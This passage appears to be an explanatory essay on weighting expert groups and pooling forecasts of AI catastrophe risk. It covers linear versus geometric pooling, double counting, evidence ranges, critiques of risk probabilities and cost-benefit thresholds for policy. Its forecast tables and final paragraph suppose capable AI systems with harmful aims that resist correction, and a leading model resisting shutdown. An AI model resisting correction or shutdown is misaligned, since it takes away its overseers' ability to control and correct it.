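The aide sorts the people she has read into practitioners, theorists, generalist forecasters and specialists in how governments have handled dangerous technologies. For each claim, she decides how much weight to give each group. Sarma and colleagues warn that there is no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters, so her weights are judgements, but she can give a reason for each.

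To judge how fast capabilities will grow, she starts by giving 4 points to practitioners, who see unreleased results, 4 to forecasters, who have practice at prediction, and 2 to theorists. She then makes three adjustments.

- **Record:** In the 2022 tournament, AI's later progress favoured the specialists over the superforecasters by about 3 to 1. The specialists included both practitioners and theorists, so she triples both groups' points, which gives 12, 6 and 4.
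- **Interest:** Many practitioners work for companies that gain when people expect rapid progress. She halves their points, which gives 6, 6 and 4.
- **Independence:** Practitioners and theorists expect rapid progress for much the same reason, that larger models have kept improving. She cuts both by a third, which gives 4, 4 and 4.

The adjustments have cancelled out, and the three groups now have equal weight. If she had stopped after looking at records, practitioners would have had more than half the total weight.

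She first gives each group 4 points on whether capable machines would have harmful aims, because nobody has a track record on that question. She then cuts the practitioners' and theorists' points by a quarter because they have a stake in the answer. She gives the policy specialists half of the weight on how companies and governments would respond, but no more, because the political experts Tetlock studied predicted no better inside their specialties than outside them.

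| Claim | Practitioners | Theorists | Forecasters | Policy specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What current systems do | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| How fast capabilities will grow | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Whether capable systems would have harmful aims | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| How companies and governments would respond | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Overall probability | Built from the other claims | | | |

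The size of a group doesn't affect its weight, because people who share the same errors are worth only a few independent opinions.

### Two ways to average

The aide now needs a rule for pooling the groups' forecasts. Linear pooling is an ordinary weighted average. If the groups' probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, and their weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, then

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

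The main alternative averages odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of o = p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. The rule takes the weighted geometric mean,

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …,

and converts the result back with p = o/(1 + o). For two groups with equal weights, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root.

The two rules give similar results when the forecasts are close. For forecasts of 30% and 60%, the linear rule gives 45% and the geometric rule gives 44.5%. The results differ more for the tournament's median estimates of extinction from AI, which were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. With equal weights, the linear rule gives 1.7% and the geometric rule gives 1.1%. Giving the AI experts four times the superforecasters' weight raises the linear result to 2.5%.

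In the eight-week project on AI risk, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. With estimates this far apart, the choice of rule for combining them matters far more.

| Weight on concerned group and sceptics | Linear rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 16% | 7.9% |
| 1 to 1 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 4.1% | 0.35% |

With equal weights and the linear rule, the combined estimate is 10%. Trusting the concerned group four times as much as the sceptics raises it to 16%, while keeping equal weights but switching to the geometric rule lowers it to 1.7%. A listener who mostly trusts the sceptics but uses the linear rule ends up more worried than one who trusts both groups equally but uses the geometric rule, and neither may realise that the choice of formula caused this.

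### Which rule to use

Neyman (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the geometric rule gives substantial weight to experts' very low probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the linear answer would have stayed at 10%, but the geometric one would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.5%. The geometric rule has also typically done better on real forecasts. The main evidence comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which tested methods of this kind on geopolitical forecasts by more than 1,300 people. But few geopolitical forecasting questions involve probabilities as small as the sceptics' 0.12%.

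The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear rule with an example in which one expert is well informed, the others add nothing, and the listener can't tell which is which. Averaging the probabilities is then exactly right. The linear rule also limits the damage one bad source can do. If the aide used the geometric rule and included LeCun's estimate of 0%, her pooled answer would be 0% whatever everyone else said.

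When one person's estimate is far from the rest, a listener needs to know how that person arrived at it. One reader of the essay objected with the example of a lottery, in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with the same numbers in a different case, the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

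*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out the conditions under which each rule is exactly right. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, and the two meanings are equally likely, the overall probability of yes is 55%, the linear average. The geometric rule is right in other situations, such as when two forecasters have separate evidence but both overstate its strength in a particular way.

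The dispute between concerned people and sceptics seems closer to the Cambridge case. Each side has its own picture of how the world works, and the listener doesn't know which one applies. The geometric rule works better within a group whose members share an outlook and differ mainly in how they judge the same evidence. One reader of the essay showed by simulation that it also does well when some experts have seen more of a developing story than others, because the better-informed ones tend to give more extreme forecasts. But neither the people at 0.12% nor those at 20% have seen more of what superintelligent machines do, so a more extreme forecast isn't a sign of better information here.

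Neyman also notes that simple averages often beat more sophisticated methods, which can fit past data too closely. This is a good reason for the aide to use round weights.

### Finishing the case

The aide now fills in each group's forecast. She uses the claim about what current systems do to interpret the other three claims, but doesn't include it as a separate factor in the calculation. She then multiplies the pooled figures for those three.

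| Claim | Practitioners | Theorists | Forecasters | Policy specialists | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines far surpass people by 2050 | 80% | 85% | 60% | | 75% | 76% |
| If so, they have harmful aims and resist correction | 10% | 50% | 4% | | 20% | 13% |
| If so, companies and governments fail to stop them | 40% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| All three | 3.2% | 34% | 1.0% | | 7.2% | 4.8% |

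Most of the gap between 7.2% and 4.8% comes from the claim about aims, where the groups disagree most.

The order of the steps also matters. If she had multiplied first and then averaged the three groups' totals with equal weights, the linear rule would have given 12.7% instead of 7.2%. The theorists give the highest probability for all three claims, and averaging claim by claim mixes their estimates with lower ones before multiplying. It is better to pool the claims separately if she thinks each group knows about different things, and to pool the totals if she thinks one group's whole view is right. She doesn't know which is true, so she should report both results.

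### Counting each fact once

The aide can easily count the same fact twice. Suppose an expert is famous because she predicted rapid AI progress. If the aide gives her more weight for that prediction and then again for her reputation, odds that should be 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and confidence rises from 75% to 90%. Similarly, if two colleagues share a financial motive, the aide shouldn't discount their views for it in full under both "interest" and "independence".

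People can also count a starting assumption twice. Suppose two experts both start from a 10% chance, collect separate evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that triples the odds, so together they should raise the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. Multiplying the odds they reported would instead give 10%, because the low starting point would count twice. Tammet and colleagues give the correct formula for a shared starting probability π:

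pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

The aide will rarely need this formula, because people who estimate the risk from AI mostly draw on the same evidence. But it shows why she should ask experts for their initial estimates as well as their final ones. She can avoid most double counting by listing each fact on its own line and assigning it to only one criterion.

### Giving a range

The aide guessed how much weight to give theorists on the question of aims. If she varies that weight from 10% to 60% and tries both pooling rules, her answer ranges from 3% to 12%, and pooling the totals raises the upper end to about 13%. She would be more honest to report "between 3% and 13%, mostly depending on whether capable machines would have harmful aims" than "7.2%", and the legislator would also learn what the experts disagree about.

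*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank faces but not the other three. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and a reasonable guess from the visible faces is one in three. He calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

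An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have plenty of evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, or she might have almost none. This difference can greatly change the result when someone combines expert opinions. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they instead reflect confidence that there will be no catastrophe, a standard rule gives about 4%.

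Lohn admits that his methods can produce strange and varied results, and that they still put numbers on things nobody can measure. But his practical advice is good. Policymakers should also ask each expert how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

### Do these numbers belong in policy?

The aide's colleagues might object that she should leave out the range too. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, all of which fail for AI existential risk.

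A forecaster can base an estimate of risk on similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. She can also base it on a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. Otherwise she has to rely on her own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

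A good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Pooling forecasts doesn't help if most forecasters have the same bias. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

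Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment shows that forecasters could exaggerate in this way without anyone detecting it, but not that they do. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if we trust any of the numbers, it should be the forecasters' rather than the AI experts'. The tournament results published since then don't support this, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off on AI. One reader made a more basic objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but if the uncertainty is as deep as they think, it is hard to see how they can know that.

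Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, agrees in part with Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court that excludes hearsay even when it is informative. Such rules are slow, but they let people with different starting views agree on a body of facts. She fears that loosening them would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. She still "strongly disagree[s]" with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI.

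Cotra worries that scientific norms may be too slow for AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and scientists took about eighty more years to reach a consensus. AI is changing much faster than that. In 2025 the evaluation group METR published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat it with newer tools, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. Cotra still hopes researchers can agree on enough facts in time to support serious technical standards, since AI systems now give them so much to study.

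Her hope may be justified for claims about what current systems do and how fast they improve, but it is harder to share for claims about the aims of much more capable machines. A legislature will probably have to act before theorists and practitioners agree. Rejecting the bill is also a decision, which amounts to treating the risk as too small to justify the cost.

### What a measure has to be worth

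Economists offer a way to decide without first settling on a probability. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. In most of the scenarios he models, the risk from AI justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce it, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

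These arguments assume that the spending works. A measure is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe > cost / (loss × share of the risk removed).

In this example, with invented figures, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. The testing bill costs $20 billion in total and would remove a tenth of the risk, so its threshold is $20 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.02%. A long pause in AI development costs $10 trillion in lost benefits and would remove a third of the risk, so its threshold is $10 trillion divided by about $333 trillion, or 3%.

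The testing bill is worth supporting at any risk estimate from 0.12% to 20%, so sceptics and concerned people can both support it without agreeing about the danger. A pause is worth supporting if the aide pools the two estimates linearly, which gives 10%, but not if she pools them geometrically, which gives 1.7%. She therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute over pooling to judge the bill in front of her, though she would to judge a pause.

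This is also why familiar tests of pooling rules can miss the problem. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, the equal-weight linear and geometric rules always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so anyone who acts only when an event is more likely than not would make the same choice under either rule. But governments guard against disasters at probabilities far below 50%, where the two rules can lead to different actions.

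The share of the risk removed is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. If testing removed only a thousandth of the risk, the bill's threshold would rise from 0.02% to 2%. If a measure made catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on development, no probability of catastrophe would justify it on these grounds. Forecasts of what will happen if a bill passes can help, but Alexander warns that they don't isolate what the bill causes. For example, a legislature might pass a strict bill because AI already looks dangerous. Catastrophe would then be more likely in the cases where the bill passed, even if the bill reduced the risk.

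The estimated loss also needs a limit. Some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss because it would prevent all future lives. That lowers the threshold almost to zero, so nearly any precaution passes, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. Sarma and colleagues add that the costs of precaution are easy to overlook. Rules can favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the research they prevent. The aide should include at least a rough estimate of these costs in the $20 billion.

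### Signs that a judgement has gone wrong

People who have seen the forecasts can choose weights that produce the answer they prefer. The aide can guard against this by writing down her weights and pooling rule before she looks up anyone's forecast. If she has already seen the forecasts, she can ask a colleague to set weights from a description of each group that leaves out its conclusions, then compare the colleague's weights with her own.

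Another sign is that one criterion alone determines her answer. She can check by removing the criteria one at a time and recalculating. If her answer changes only when she removes "interest", for example, she has only decided whose motives she dislikes. One criterion may deserve to outweigh the others for a particular claim, as direct experience does for claims about current systems, but it is unlikely to deserve that much weight for every claim.

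A judgement has also gone wrong if new outcomes never change it. Someone whose estimate of AI's future abilities stayed the same after AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within three months should be able to explain why. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments will prompt a reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

The aide can also work out in advance how far a result should move her. In the earlier example, the theorists gave a 40% chance that a leading model would resist shutdown by a stated date, and the practitioners and forecasters gave 10%. If it happens, she should multiply the theorists' weight on the question of aims by four relative to the others, which raises her linear answer from 7% to about 12%. If it doesn't, their weight falls by a third relative to the others, and her answer drops to about 6%.
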